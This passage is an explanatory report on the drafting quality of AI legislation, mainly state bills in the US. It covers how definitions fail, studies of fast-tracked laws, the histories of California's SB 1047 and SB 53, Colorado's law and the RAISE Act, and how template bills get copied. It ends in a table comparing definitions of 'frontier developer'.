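# Drafting quality and definitions in rapidly written AI bills

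## How an AI bill gets its wording, and how a definition fails

An AI bill is a proposed statute that places duties on the people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence, or that gives a public body some task concerning it. A few definitions determine which models or products it covers, which companies are responsible for them, and which harms or uses trigger the duties. American legislators have introduced thousands of such bills since 2023, and some of the resulting laws have not lasted long. Colorado passed a broad law on AI and discrimination in 2024, postponed it in 2025, and repealed and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it would have taken effect, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by the startup advocacy group Engine. Colorado's legislators were also facing a federal lawsuit, so bad drafting was at most part of the reason. A definitional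 failure is a statutory definition that covers the wrong things, that nobody can apply, or that refers to something that does not exist.

### Who writes a bill, and when the words can change

Every bill has a sponsor, the legislator who introduces it, and the sponsor's staff usually decide what it should achieve. Lawyers in an official drafting office, who serve the legislature as a whole, mostly write the statutory language. Members of the US House of Representatives don't have to use the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, but its attorneys work on most House legislation. The Office describes its service as non-partisan, impartial and confidential, and it doesn't take requests from the public. Its guide for clients, *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), lists questions a drafter has to ask, beginning with scope, such as whether a policy that applies to the states also applies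 to the territories, or whether one that applies to individuals also applies to corporations. An AI bill raises further questions of scope, such as whether a rule for developers binds a university or a hobbyist who modifies a free model.

By statute, the Office must give members a "clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies", as its then head, Sandra Strokoff, told a House subcommittee in 2014. Budget Counsel, a reference site, reprints her testimony. A drafter can warn a member that a definition covers hospital billing software, but if the member wants it that way, the duty to be faithful means the Office will draft it skillfully as requested.

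Companies, trade associations and campaign groups also write text for bills, often as "model bills", templates that any legislator may adapt. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched AI bills for language from three such templates and found it in both state and federal bills. The human-resources software company Workday reportedly developed one of the templates.

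Much of this happens out of public view. In Oregon's 1999 session, the drafting office received 4,240 requests, but the two chambers accepted only 3,308 measures for introduction, according to the Oregon Legislature's *How an Idea*. After introduction, a bill normally goes to a committee, which may hold hearings and rewrite it, then to a vote of the full chamber, and then through the same steps in the other chamber. Both chambers must pass identical text. A federal bill becomes law if the President signs it, if ten days pass without action while Congress is in session, or if two thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Governors have similar powers. In New York, the governor may also sign a bill on condition that the legislature pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, making agreed changes to the new law.

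A bill's wording can change at any of these points. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces one requirement through the drafts of California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The first version did not require developers to hire outside evaluators. Legislators added the requirement in July 2025 and had removed it by the enrolled text, the version that both chambers passed. Such changes are ordinary politics, but each can remove a clause and leave behind the definition written for it, or remove the definition and leave the clause.

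Legislative deadlines also put pressure on drafters. Most states work in two-year sessions, and MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the tracking page of a firm that follows bills for clients, reports that in 21 of the 44 states midway through such a session, AI bills unfinished at the end of 2025 died and had to be reintroduced. Once a bill is signed, a regulator or a court may interpret a mistake generously, but only another statute can remove it.

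### Why the definitions decide a law's reach

Operative provisions create duties, powers or penalties, and definitions set the meaning of the words they use. Changing a definition can therefore change a duty even if the wording of the duty stays the same. For example, the sentence "A developer of a covered model shall publish a safety plan" applies to a student with a laptop if "covered model" means any program that generates text, but only to a few companies if it means a model that cost $100 million to train.

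CSIS compared nine frameworks (six state bills, a European code, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic) and found wide agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. The frameworks differed on who must comply, which models to cover, which risks to consider and how much harm counts as catastrophic. Pham and colleagues describe AI legislation as a battleground over definitions, and note that lobbyists often target definitions to influence a bill's coverage.

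In a definition, "means" closes a list and "includes" leaves it open, so the phrase "includes, but is not limited to" is redundant, as the House Office of the Legislative Counsel explains. A reader who sees that phrase in one clause may also infer a limit in the next, where the drafter wrote only "includes". Text added to an existing statute takes on all of that statute's general definitions, and "this Act" within the new text refers to the old law. An AI clause added to a consumer code may therefore inherit a definition of "service" that its sponsor had not read.

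Bills aimed at the most capable systems also need some technical terms. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Drafters use it as a proxy for capability, and most US bills set the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on specialised data and at a small part of the original cost, so drafters must decide who counts as the developer of the result. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model gains similar abilities with less computation and may fall below a compute threshold.

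Even the unit is easy to get wrong. An otherwise careful CSIS comparison expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", which is a speed, but the thresholds under discussion count total operations. A bill that copied that definition would measure how fast the computers ran, regardless of how long they ran.

### A working list of failures

Suppose a state wants to protect teenagers from companion chatbots, programs that play the part of a friend or partner. The definitions in its (invented) bill could go wrong in these ways:

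- Over-inclusion, which catches cases the authors did not intend: "companion chatbot" means any software that replies in ordinary language, so a bank's help window has to carry suicide-prevention notices.
- Under-inclusion, which misses cases they did intend: "companion chatbot" means a chatbot sold by subscription, and the most popular one is free.
- An undefined term: the duties fall on a "deployer", while the definitions section explains only "operator".
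- A dangling reference, which cites a clause or definition that does not exist: the bill exempts a "small provider" within the meaning of section 2(k), and section 2 stops at (j).
- A definition cycle, in which definitions depend on each other: a "companion chatbot" is a chatbot offered by a "companion service", and a "companion service" is a business that offers companion chatbots.
- A number that goes out of date: the bill covers chatbots whose underlying model cost more than $100 million to train, and three years later an equally persuasive one costs $5 million.

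A good proofreader who knew nothing about AI could find an undefined term, a dangling reference or a circular definition. Noticing that a definition covers too much or too little takes someone who knows the products. A problem with a number in the definition is harder still to catch, because the number may be right on the day of the vote and become wrong later.

Some circular definitions are harmless, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit reports and background checks, has a harmful one. It defines a "consumer report" partly as a communication by a "consumer reporting agency", and a "consumer reporting agency" partly as a business that assembles information in order to furnish "consumer reports". Pham and colleagues, who find such loops by mapping a bill's definitions as a graph, report that data brokers have relied on these definitions to argue that they are not agencies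 selling reports and that parts of the law therefore do not apply to them.

Deliberate vagueness is a separate category. Legislators sometimes leave a term "vague by design," as Pham and colleagues put it, and expect regulators or courts to settle it. CSIS describes the EU AI Act's four obligations for the most powerful models as broadly worded, without specific compliance measures, because legislators chose to leave those to a later code of practice. The argument they had postponed resumed when the code's drafters asked for outside evaluation of models and the industry objected that they had gone beyond the Act.

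In practice, a planned gap differs from a failure because the bill gives somebody the job of filling it. Courts have interpreted "reasonable care" for generations, and an agency with power to write rules can define a new term. A vague term with neither courts' past decisions nor an agency to define it may still be deliberate, since two camps that cannot agree may both prefer vague wording to defeat. But then the companies' own lawyers will be the first to decide what it means. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel tells its clients that legislation may be the wrong tool where a policy is too difficult to state with enough specificity.

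### How many AI bills there are

Counting AI bills requires first defining one, and the counts differ for much the same reasons that the bills do. Pham and colleagues, a team from the ACLU and Brown, found 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them federal and 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C. They searched for keywords, then dropped bills that mention AI only in passing, such as an Arizona bill on pornography with a single reference to facial recognition. They also left out budget bills, and Puerto Rico's, which are generally in Spanish. Roughly 30% of the remaining bills would set up task forces. Only 319 fell in the group that places requirements such as audits and impact assessments on those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk areas. A faulty definition can do the most damage in these bills.

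MultiState lists 1,208 state AI bills for 2025, using a broad definition that includes self-driving cars and budget items. The National Conference of State Legislatures, counting only bills aimed at the private sector, had 589, up from 86 in 2023, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), an article from IAPP, the privacy profession's association. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts 210 because it looked for measures likely to create direct compliance duties for companies.

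Broad counts of laws enacted in 2025 are much closer together. MultiState counts 145. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 150, but it includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and it acknowledges that this filter probably gives an incomplete picture. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives a count of 159 from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Few of these laws regulate the AI companies themselves. *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, counts 26 that do among the 136 on an earlier version of MultiState's list.

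The flow of AI bills did not slow in 2026. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free State Foundation, 2026) reported that the National Conference of State Legislatures had logged more than 800 by 20 March, and by the time most sessions were closing Engine put the total above 1,500, in 45 states. Enactments ran slightly behind the year before, at 109 by 1 July against 121, on Brennen's count. In December CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained of overly broad definitions and of terms that vary from state to state. Its members would bear the cost of complying, but CSIS also found that terms vary among the frontier bills.

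### Four possible causes

A definition can fail because of haste, too many authors, political compromise, or a technology that is hard to define, and each cause calls for a different response. If the bill was rushed, the legislature can improve the text by taking more time. If too many people had a hand in it, extra months may make it worse, because each brings another amendment, and the bill needs one editor with control of the final version. If the wording is lopsided because of a compromise, better drafting can't fix it, because the legislators agreed to that wording and a lawyer who tidied it would lose their votes. If the technology is hard to define, even a patient and united legislature would write a definition that aged badly, and would do better to work on a procedure for revising it.

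Real cases seldom have a single cause. Stanford HAI presents Colorado's law as a case study in how hard it is to put sweeping rules into operation, but the legislature tried to narrow the law in 2025 and could agree only on a delay, which looks like a political problem. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, expressly covered distilled models, and the final text does not. CSIS thinks it likely that legislators saw that the earlier wording would have missed small, powerful models made by other techniques. That reason is technical, but the change also brought the bill closer to California's. Haste is probably the easiest of the four possible causes to check, since legislatures date each version of a bill that they publish.

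## What haste does to a bill's text

It is harder to measure how well a law was written than how long it took, so most researchers use a proxy, such as how soon the legislature amended the law or how many corrected copies of a document the printers had to issue. These proxies are crude, since a new government may amend a well-drafted law because it dislikes the policy. The evidence that haste leads to worse drafting is also mixed.

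### Studies of fast laws

Czibik and Tóth (2014), in *The Quality of Hungarian Legislation 1998-2012*, used records on the Hungarian parliament's website to count the days between a bill's introduction and the law's publication. The average fell to 41 days under the government elected in 2010, from between 56 and 84 under its predecessors. Parliament amended 26% of the laws published in 2011 and 22% of those published in 2012 within a year of publication, compared with less than 10% in each year between the 2006 election and the end of 2009.

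But a lot else changed in Hungary in 2010. The new government passed about 19 laws a month, more than any other government since 1990. Bills from individual members of parliament, which can skip ministerial and public consultation, rose from 10–20% of the total to 30–50%. The government was also replacing the constitution, which alone would have required rewriting many statutes more than once. Czibik and Tóth call their results preliminary and present them as descriptive.

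Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, studied more than 2,500 laws from France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012. They used a survival model, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment, to estimate how long laws last before their first amendment. The model gives each factor a hazard ratio, where 1 means the factor makes no difference to the rate of amendment and a ratio above 1 means it is associated with a higher rate. The ratio for time spent in parliament, on a logarithmic scale, was about 1.1, which means that doubling a bill's time was associated with a rate of amendment 6 or 7% higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if haste led to more amendments, but the estimate is so weak that there may be no relationship at all.

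More days in the chamber did not measurably improve a law's stability. One plausible explanation, which Brenner and Fazekas had anticipated, is that some bills take a long time because people are fighting over them, and the losers come back later to seek changes. Laws that had an impact assessment, a study of a proposed law's likely effects before the vote, were amended for the first time at a rate 32 to 42% lower than laws without one. Governments don't choose at random which bills to assess, so some of that gap may come from picking the tidier ones. Still, the difference suggests that studying a law's likely effects may have done a good deal for its stability.

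Lewallen (2016), in *Legislative Error and the "Politics of Haste"*, studied "star prints" among US Senate committee reports from 1981 to 2012. A star print is a corrected edition, marked with a small star on its title page, that replaces a document issued with a mistake. Errors were linked to unified control of Congress, new majority parties, inexperienced committee members and committee workload. In a later summary, Lewallen (2017), in *Why Congressional Republicans may come to regret moving so quickly*, put the effect of unified control at about 10% and added that errors rise when funding for the Senate's drafting office falls. Congress had cut that office's budget by almost 14% in 2013–14 and by another 11% at the end of 2015.

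Lewallen measures something closer to a shortage of experienced people for the amount of work, which probably feels like haste to those doing it. Despite his paper's title, he doesn't time any bills. One of his examples is a 2013 proposal that would have funded the whole federal government with $967 million, when its sponsor meant $967 billion. Another is a 2012 bill to freeze federal regulation until unemployment fell below 6%, which mistakenly referred to the "employment" rate. The debate rule that was supposed to approve the correction also had a typo.

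### The Dangerous Dogs Act and its neighbours

In the United Kingdom, a government can ask Parliament to take a bill through all its stages in a few days or even one. The House of Lords Constitution Committee examined this practice in *Fast-track Legislation* (2009). It heard 14 witnesses and listed more than 30 such bills from the previous two decades, which one witness estimated at under 5% of the total. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad". When the committee asked for examples of fast-tracked laws that had proved redundant or unworkable, the Law Society's representative could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991.

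The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 restricted dogs by type, and owners went to court to argue over whether their animals were of the pit bull type at all. The government had responded to a run of attacks on adults and children by giving the House of Commons a timetable in which the detailed committee stage would run from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m. and the whole bill would be finished by 4 a.m. Kenneth Baker, the home secretary who introduced the Act, said it worked until Parliament weakened the rule that banned dogs must be destroyed, which gave owners a reason to keep litigating. He may be right, but the vague category was in the Act from the start. The House of Lords spent the usual amount of time on the bill and also left the word "type" in.

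The House of Lords Constitution Committee listed fast-tracked bills in an appendix, with the reasons for each. Seven were rushed through to fix anomalies or doubts in existing law. A 1990 bill undid a mistake that had made owners of holiday caravans liable for a local tax. A 1994 bill stopped the Railways Act 1993 from accidentally reducing the jurisdiction of the railway police. The two Acts containing these mistakes are not on the committee's list, so they presumably passed at ordinary speed.

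Witnesses disagreed about the drafting of the Criminal Evidence (Witness Anonymity) Act 2008, which passed in under three weeks after a court ruling had put a number of convictions in doubt. The Law Society called it an ideal model of fast-tracking because the government had consulted lawyers and listened to them. JUSTICE, a legal campaign group, called it poorly drafted.

### How mistakes get in

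A short timetable affects the official drafters first. *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter*, an archived page from the US Senate's drafting office, says that drafters must carefully relate a new measure to earlier laws, often under "severe time limitations". The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says that fast-tracking leaves ministries and drafters to settle policy and text at the same time and gives legislators less time to catch legal errors.

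For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Gluck and Bressman asked 137 congressional staff members 85 questions about how they write laws. The answers confirmed that the drafting offices write much of the text. They also showed that committees generally don't talk to one another, so the same word may mean different things in two parts of one statute. In the second article from the survey, Bressman and Gluck report that staff repeatedly said, without being asked, that personnel, structure and process drive the details of drafting.

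The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, is the famous example of what haste can do to a bill's text. Senate leaders built it by merging two committees' bills. One clause offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State", although the federal government ended up running the exchanges in most states. Negotiators from the two chambers would normally have cleaned up the text in a conference. Congress had worked on the bill for most of a year and skipped only that last step. In January 2010 the Democrats lost the Senate seat that let them overcome a filibuster, so the House passed the Senate's version unchanged. Opponents of the law sued over the four words, and Osofsky (2020) writes in *Agency Legislative Fixes* that drafting mistakes nearly undid the Act. The Supreme Court upheld the credits in 2015.

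The 2017 tax law, which Osofsky calls rife with mistakes, took seven weeks from introduction to final passage. Late in the process, drafters merged several categories of building improvement into one and left out the line that would have let owners write off the cost over 15 years. Shops and restaurants that renovated had to spread the deduction over 39 years until Congress corrected the omission in 2020.

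An AI bill can break in the same way. Suppose the sponsor of the invented companion-chatbot bill agrees on the last night to spare small firms, and replaces "operator" in the definitions with "large operator". Section 4 still orders every "operator" to post a notice, but the bill no longer defines that term. Searching the text for the old word would reveal the problem, but someone with ten minutes and forty other bills to review will probably read only the page that changed.

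State legislatures face an end-of-session rush every year. The Indiana Lawyer's *In mad dash by state lawmakers, errors can happen* quotes the leader of the state's Senate on an end-of-session "avalanche" that overwhelms the drafting agency. In the first week of March 2026, The Framework Newsletter (2026) counted 78 chatbot bills pending in 27 states. Sessions were due to end in Oregon on 9 March, Washington on 12 March and Florida on 13 March. Utah's session ended on 6 March, and two AI bills still needed a final vote at the start of that day.

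Haste also favours text that already exists. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the Lords committee that when an emergency bill is moving, officials with "one or two things from the back pocket" find it nearly irresistible to add them. The United Kingdom's Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act, which took a month to pass after the attacks of September 2001, included powers to freeze assets that went well beyond terrorism. Seven years later the government used them to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, which few of the legislators who voted for the act had probably foreseen.

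Bills on frontier models also need a technical check of their thresholds, which lawyers can't do alone. Somebody has to estimate how many operations each existing model took to train, see which side of the threshold it falls on, and do the same for the models likely to exist when the law takes effect. Developers often don't publish those figures, so the check requires outside experts, who are hard to find in the last week of a session. A hurried legislature can let an agency set the threshold instead. The congressional staff in Gluck and Bressman's survey were comfortable with that kind of delegation, and 93% said that drafters intend agencies to fill gaps within their expertise. One of them remarked that with anything related to technology, "you don't want to prescribe". But the bill then also has to give the agency power to change the threshold, and sponsors often bargain that power away.

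### Five AI bills by the calendar

The table gives the time from introduction to final passage by both chambers. For the New York bill, the count starts from the Assembly version, which came first.

| Bill | Introduced | Final passage | Days | Amended versions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 10 April 2024 | 8 May 2024 | 28 | Amended in both chambers | Signed in May 2024, postponed in 2025, replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
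| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 99 | 2 | Signed in December 2025 on condition of further changes |
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 29 August 2024 | 204 | 10 | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 13 September 2025 | 249 | At least 4 | Signed on 29 September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | None | 135 by 5 December 2026 | None adopted | Pending in Congress |

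Version counts are only roughly comparable across states because California prints a new version whenever a chamber amends a bill, New York adds a letter to the bill number, and Colorado prints the text again after each reading.

Total days also overstate how long the final text of a slower bill was available for review. California's legislators last amended SB 1047 on 22 August 2024 and finished voting a week later. They last amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025 and finished voting eight days later. Each bill was more than half a year old, but its final text had been public for only about a week. State constitutions set a minimum for this interval. California requires the final text to be online for 72 hours before a vote, and New York requires it to be on legislators' desks for three legislative days. The governor can waive the rule in both states, but in California only for an emergency.

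### SB 1047: ten rounds and a veto

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Before training such a model, developers would have had to consider whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to build in a way to shut the model down. They would also have had to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

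Start-ups and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, objected at once. They feared that a small firm fine-tuning somebody else's model would become a covered developer, or that the original developer would be held responsible for what others did with a copy. Over the spring and summer, Wiener limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train and dropped the test of similar performance. He limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. He also set a level of spending on fine-tuning at which responsibility for a model would pass to the firm that modified it. The Senate had approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, before many of these changes were made.

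The largest revision came in mid-August, in the Assembly's appropriations committee, after the AI company Anthropic sent a letter asking for changes. The committee removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provisions, and changed the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe to a duty to take "reasonable care". It also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

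Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 a month after it passed. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size, but did not complain of undefined terms or broken cross-references. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one.

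The bill had based coverage on computing power since its first draft. Ten rounds of amendment changed the threshold, the cost floor and the penalties, but not that choice. Some of the changes made the bill more open to Newsom's criticism, because Wiener removed the test of similar performance to reassure start-ups, and that test might have caught a few of the cheaper models Newsom was worried about. More weeks of the same process would probably have left the basis of coverage unchanged, whether or not it was a flaw.

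### The year after the veto

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to work out what a law on frontier models should look like. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed the bill. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished in June, a little under nine months after the veto.

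The group's final text, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended transparency about how companies manage risk, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and an incident reporting system. The group advised legislators to match any threshold to the purpose of the rule. It considered training compute the most attractive cost-based measure for the time being, but recommended combining it with other measures and providing a way to revise or replace it as the technology changed. This was considerably more favorable to SB 1047's approach than the veto message had been.

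Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and expanded it in July in light of the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes it as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". It requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but sets no standard for how well they must do it. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

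Even this bill changed a great deal at the end. The committee's analysis of the 5 September text lists a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections. They had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk". The attorney general could no longer adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department would send the legislature recommendations once a year. The hearing was on 11 September, and the analysis warns that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions on amendments printed late the previous week.

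Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law uses the same training-compute threshold, 10^26 operations, and applies its main duties to fewer companies. If he had vetoed SB 1047 because of the danger of ignoring small models, it is hard to see why he signed SB 53. Mostly, the duties had become lighter, and an expert report had given him a reason to accept this kind of law. The extra year produced a bill he would sign, but it is less clear that it produced a better definition of the models to regulate.

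### Why five bills can't settle it

The four finished bills do not clearly show that haste leads to worse outcomes, because the pattern depends on how the outcomes are ranked. Colorado took 28 days and had to replace its law, New York took 99 and had to amend its law, SB 1047 took 204 and was vetoed, and SB 53 took 249 and still stands. If those outcomes ran from worst to best, the speeds would fall in the matching order by chance only once in 24 times. But nobody fixed the ranking in advance, and a veto is arguably the worst outcome because it leaves the sponsor with nothing. If the veto is ranked worst, the outcomes no longer improve steadily with time.

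The number of days a bill took is also an unreliable measure of how hastily it was written. SB 53 followed ten drafts of SB 1047, a veto message and an expert report, so one could fairly say that California spent 19 months on it. Colorado's sponsors started from a bill already before Connecticut's legislature, so the 28-day count understates the age of their text. New York routinely passes chapter amendments, so the one to the RAISE Act is as likely to reflect bargaining as bad drafting.

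The bills also differ in subject matter. Colorado's law covered employers, lenders, landlords and others who use AI in important decisions, so it had far more potential opponents than a bill aimed at a handful of laboratories, whatever the quality of its definitions. People tend to study these five bills because they were famous or troubled. Dozens of state AI bills pass quickly every spring and get little attention afterward, perhaps because they work or because nobody enforces them. A fair test would compare many bills from the same state and session, measure the time between the final text and the vote, and count only errors that can be identified without political judgement, such as undefined terms and references to missing clauses.

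### What waiting costs

Supporters of fast legislation have a serious argument. Baker bluntly asked the Lords committee to suppose that he had done nothing about dangerous dogs and another child had been killed that July. Because the parliamentary year starts in the autumn, a bill that missed the summer would have waited nearly a year. An AI bill that misses the end of a state's session can face a similar wait, or a longer one if the legislature meets every other year. California had no law of this kind for the 15 months between the veto and the start of 2026, while the leading companies released several generations of models under their own rules.

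Newsom accepted in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His expert group went further, warning that the opportunity to set up effective rules might not last indefinitely. Slow drafting can even make a definition worse, because a threshold that takes two years to negotiate describes the models of two years ago.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act was drafted quickly and fairly well. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it seven weeks after publishing a much longer discussion draft, having closed a gap that would have let a developer with no revenue escape the bill's duties altogether. The bill then slowed down for reasons that have little to do with its wording. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats regard it as a nonstarter because it would displace state laws. They also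 report a fear that Republicans will try to force through a bill of their own choosing in the session after the November elections. They expected none of the competing AI bills to pass in 2026.

A legislature that passes a law quickly can plan to reconsider it later. According to the House of Lords Library, the Lords committee wanted a presumption in favour of formal review after passage and of sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. The committee's case studies show how these safeguards can fail. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 and renewed it year after year, in one form or another, until it moved many of the provisions into a permanent statute in 2000. The detention powers of 2001 also had to be renewed. When the courts found those powers incompatible with human rights law, the government replaced them in 17 days,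 to meet what JUSTICE called an artificial deadline set by its own earlier emergency law.

Colorado tried a different remedy, a long delay before the law took effect. Governor Jared Polis stated reservations when he signed SB 24-205 and urged legislators to improve it before its start date in February 2026. Drafters had almost two years to do so but couldn't get the votes to pass a second bill in time.

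## Copied clauses, model bills and company drafts

Drafters in a hurry often adapt an existing bill, as Colorado's sponsors did with one from Connecticut. Somebody has already fitted together its definitions, exceptions and penalties, and a sponsor can tell doubtful colleagues that another state has debated the issues.

### What copying saves and what it brings along

Copying keeps definitions consistent across states. A company usually offers the same model everywhere, so it would rather check that model against one definition of "frontier developer" than against a dozen slightly different ones. But companies disagree about which text the states should share. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that when Massachusetts was considering AI safety rules, OpenAI urged legislators to consider a requirement like one in an Illinois bill, while Anthropic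 supported the Massachusetts Senate's version.

A phrase that courts have already interpreted is also safer than a new one. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have displaced for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that this phrase appears in no existing legislation on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Courts therefore have no firm precedent for deciding which state laws would survive.

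This advantage is smaller for AI bills than for most, because courts have barely begun to interpret AI statutes. A drafter who copies California's SB 53, in force only since January 2026, gets wording that lobbyists spent months attacking, which has some value but doesn't show how a judge would interpret it.

Copying also carries risks. A clause may rely on a definition or code section that exists only in its home state, or it may contain an unnoticed mistake that several legislatures then enact. The original drafter also had their own purposes. For example, if Workday did write the template on automated decisions attributed to it, it was drafting rules for its own market.

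### Counting the copies

Pham and colleagues measured how far three such templates had spread among the 1,804 AI bills they studied. The first was the Workday text. The second was the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released in December 2023. The third was a model act that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state legislators and businesses, finalised in August 2024.

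The researchers' software split each text into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and scored pairs of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more against the bill.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills were |
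|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, New York and Massachusetts 2 each; Washington State 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Washington State, Oklahoma and Rhode Island 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

That makes 25 matches, or about 1.4% of the bills, which is almost certainly an underestimate of copying. The researchers cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI keywords. This left an average of 23% of the text in the 245 bills affected, so any copied clauses elsewhere in those bills were missed. They also compared bills only with the three templates, so they could not detect one state copying another's bill, as Colorado did.

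The ten-sentence rule matters most for definitions, because a definition is often a single sentence. A bill could copy its definitions of "developer" and "deployer" from a template and never count as a match if the rest of its text is new. A bill with a high score can also differ in legal effect from the text it matches, since changing "and" to "or", or inserting "large" before "operator", barely changes the score but can change who has to comply.

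Similarity also doesn't show who copied whom. The news site The Record made the Workday template public in March 2024, but three of the matching bills date from 2023. Pham and colleagues say that Workday may have shared its text with legislators privately, or that the bills may have influenced the template. The Record had found similar language in six state bills. The ACLU and Brown team largely confirmed this, but added a bill from Oklahoma and dropped Connecticut's SB 2, which fell below their cut-off. Colorado's sponsors adapted SB 2, so whether Colorado's law can be traced to the Workday template depends on the cut-off chosen.

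Matches with the Workday template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The researchers think press coverage and campaigning against the template may be part of the reason. The 2025 figure covers only three and a half months, but the Lawyers' Committee template gained five matches in that time, so the shorter period does not fully explain the drop.

The closest copy in the study is the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a US Senate bill that the ACLU itself endorsed. It follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence but omits the template's title on data security. Its definitions are also circular. "Process" means an operation on "personal data", "personal data" excludes "de-identified data", and the definition of "de-identified data" relies on "process". Pham and colleagues treat the loop as minor and would break it by deleting the reference to personal data from the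 definition of "process". They do not report whether the template has the same loop, though the close copying makes that a reasonable guess.

### How California's wording travelled

The most widely adopted text in recent AI legislation comes from a statute, California's SB 53. Bullock reports that the transparency provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, are substantially identical to those of SB 53, and that the June federal draft copied some of its transparency provisions from SB 53 almost verbatim. New York's legislature had passed rather different wording, but the governor demanded changes as a condition of signing, which brought the law into line with California's.

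Legislators mostly changed what surrounds the shared provisions. New York gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write rules. Illinois added independent audits, which auditors must carry out "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but gave no agency explicit power to define those standards and practices. The federal draft would have let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the documents that companies publish.

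These additions can matter more than the copied duties. Under SB 53, a company can comply by publishing a document that addresses every required item but contains almost no substance. Bullock gives xAI's brief and general framework as an example. A state that copies the duty to publish without adding a power to set a minimum standard copies that weakness too.

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, adds rules on children's use of chatbots to definitions copied from California. Its findings are also adapted from California's, with agriculture replacing wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI. The table compares the Illinois and California definitions of "frontier developer".

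| Part of the definition | California SB 53 | The Illinois child-protection bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | The same words |
| Where to find the computing test | "technical specifications found in subdivision (i)" | "technical specifications described in the definition of 'frontier model'" |
| Universities | No exemption in the definition | Exempt "to the extent that" they are doing academic research |
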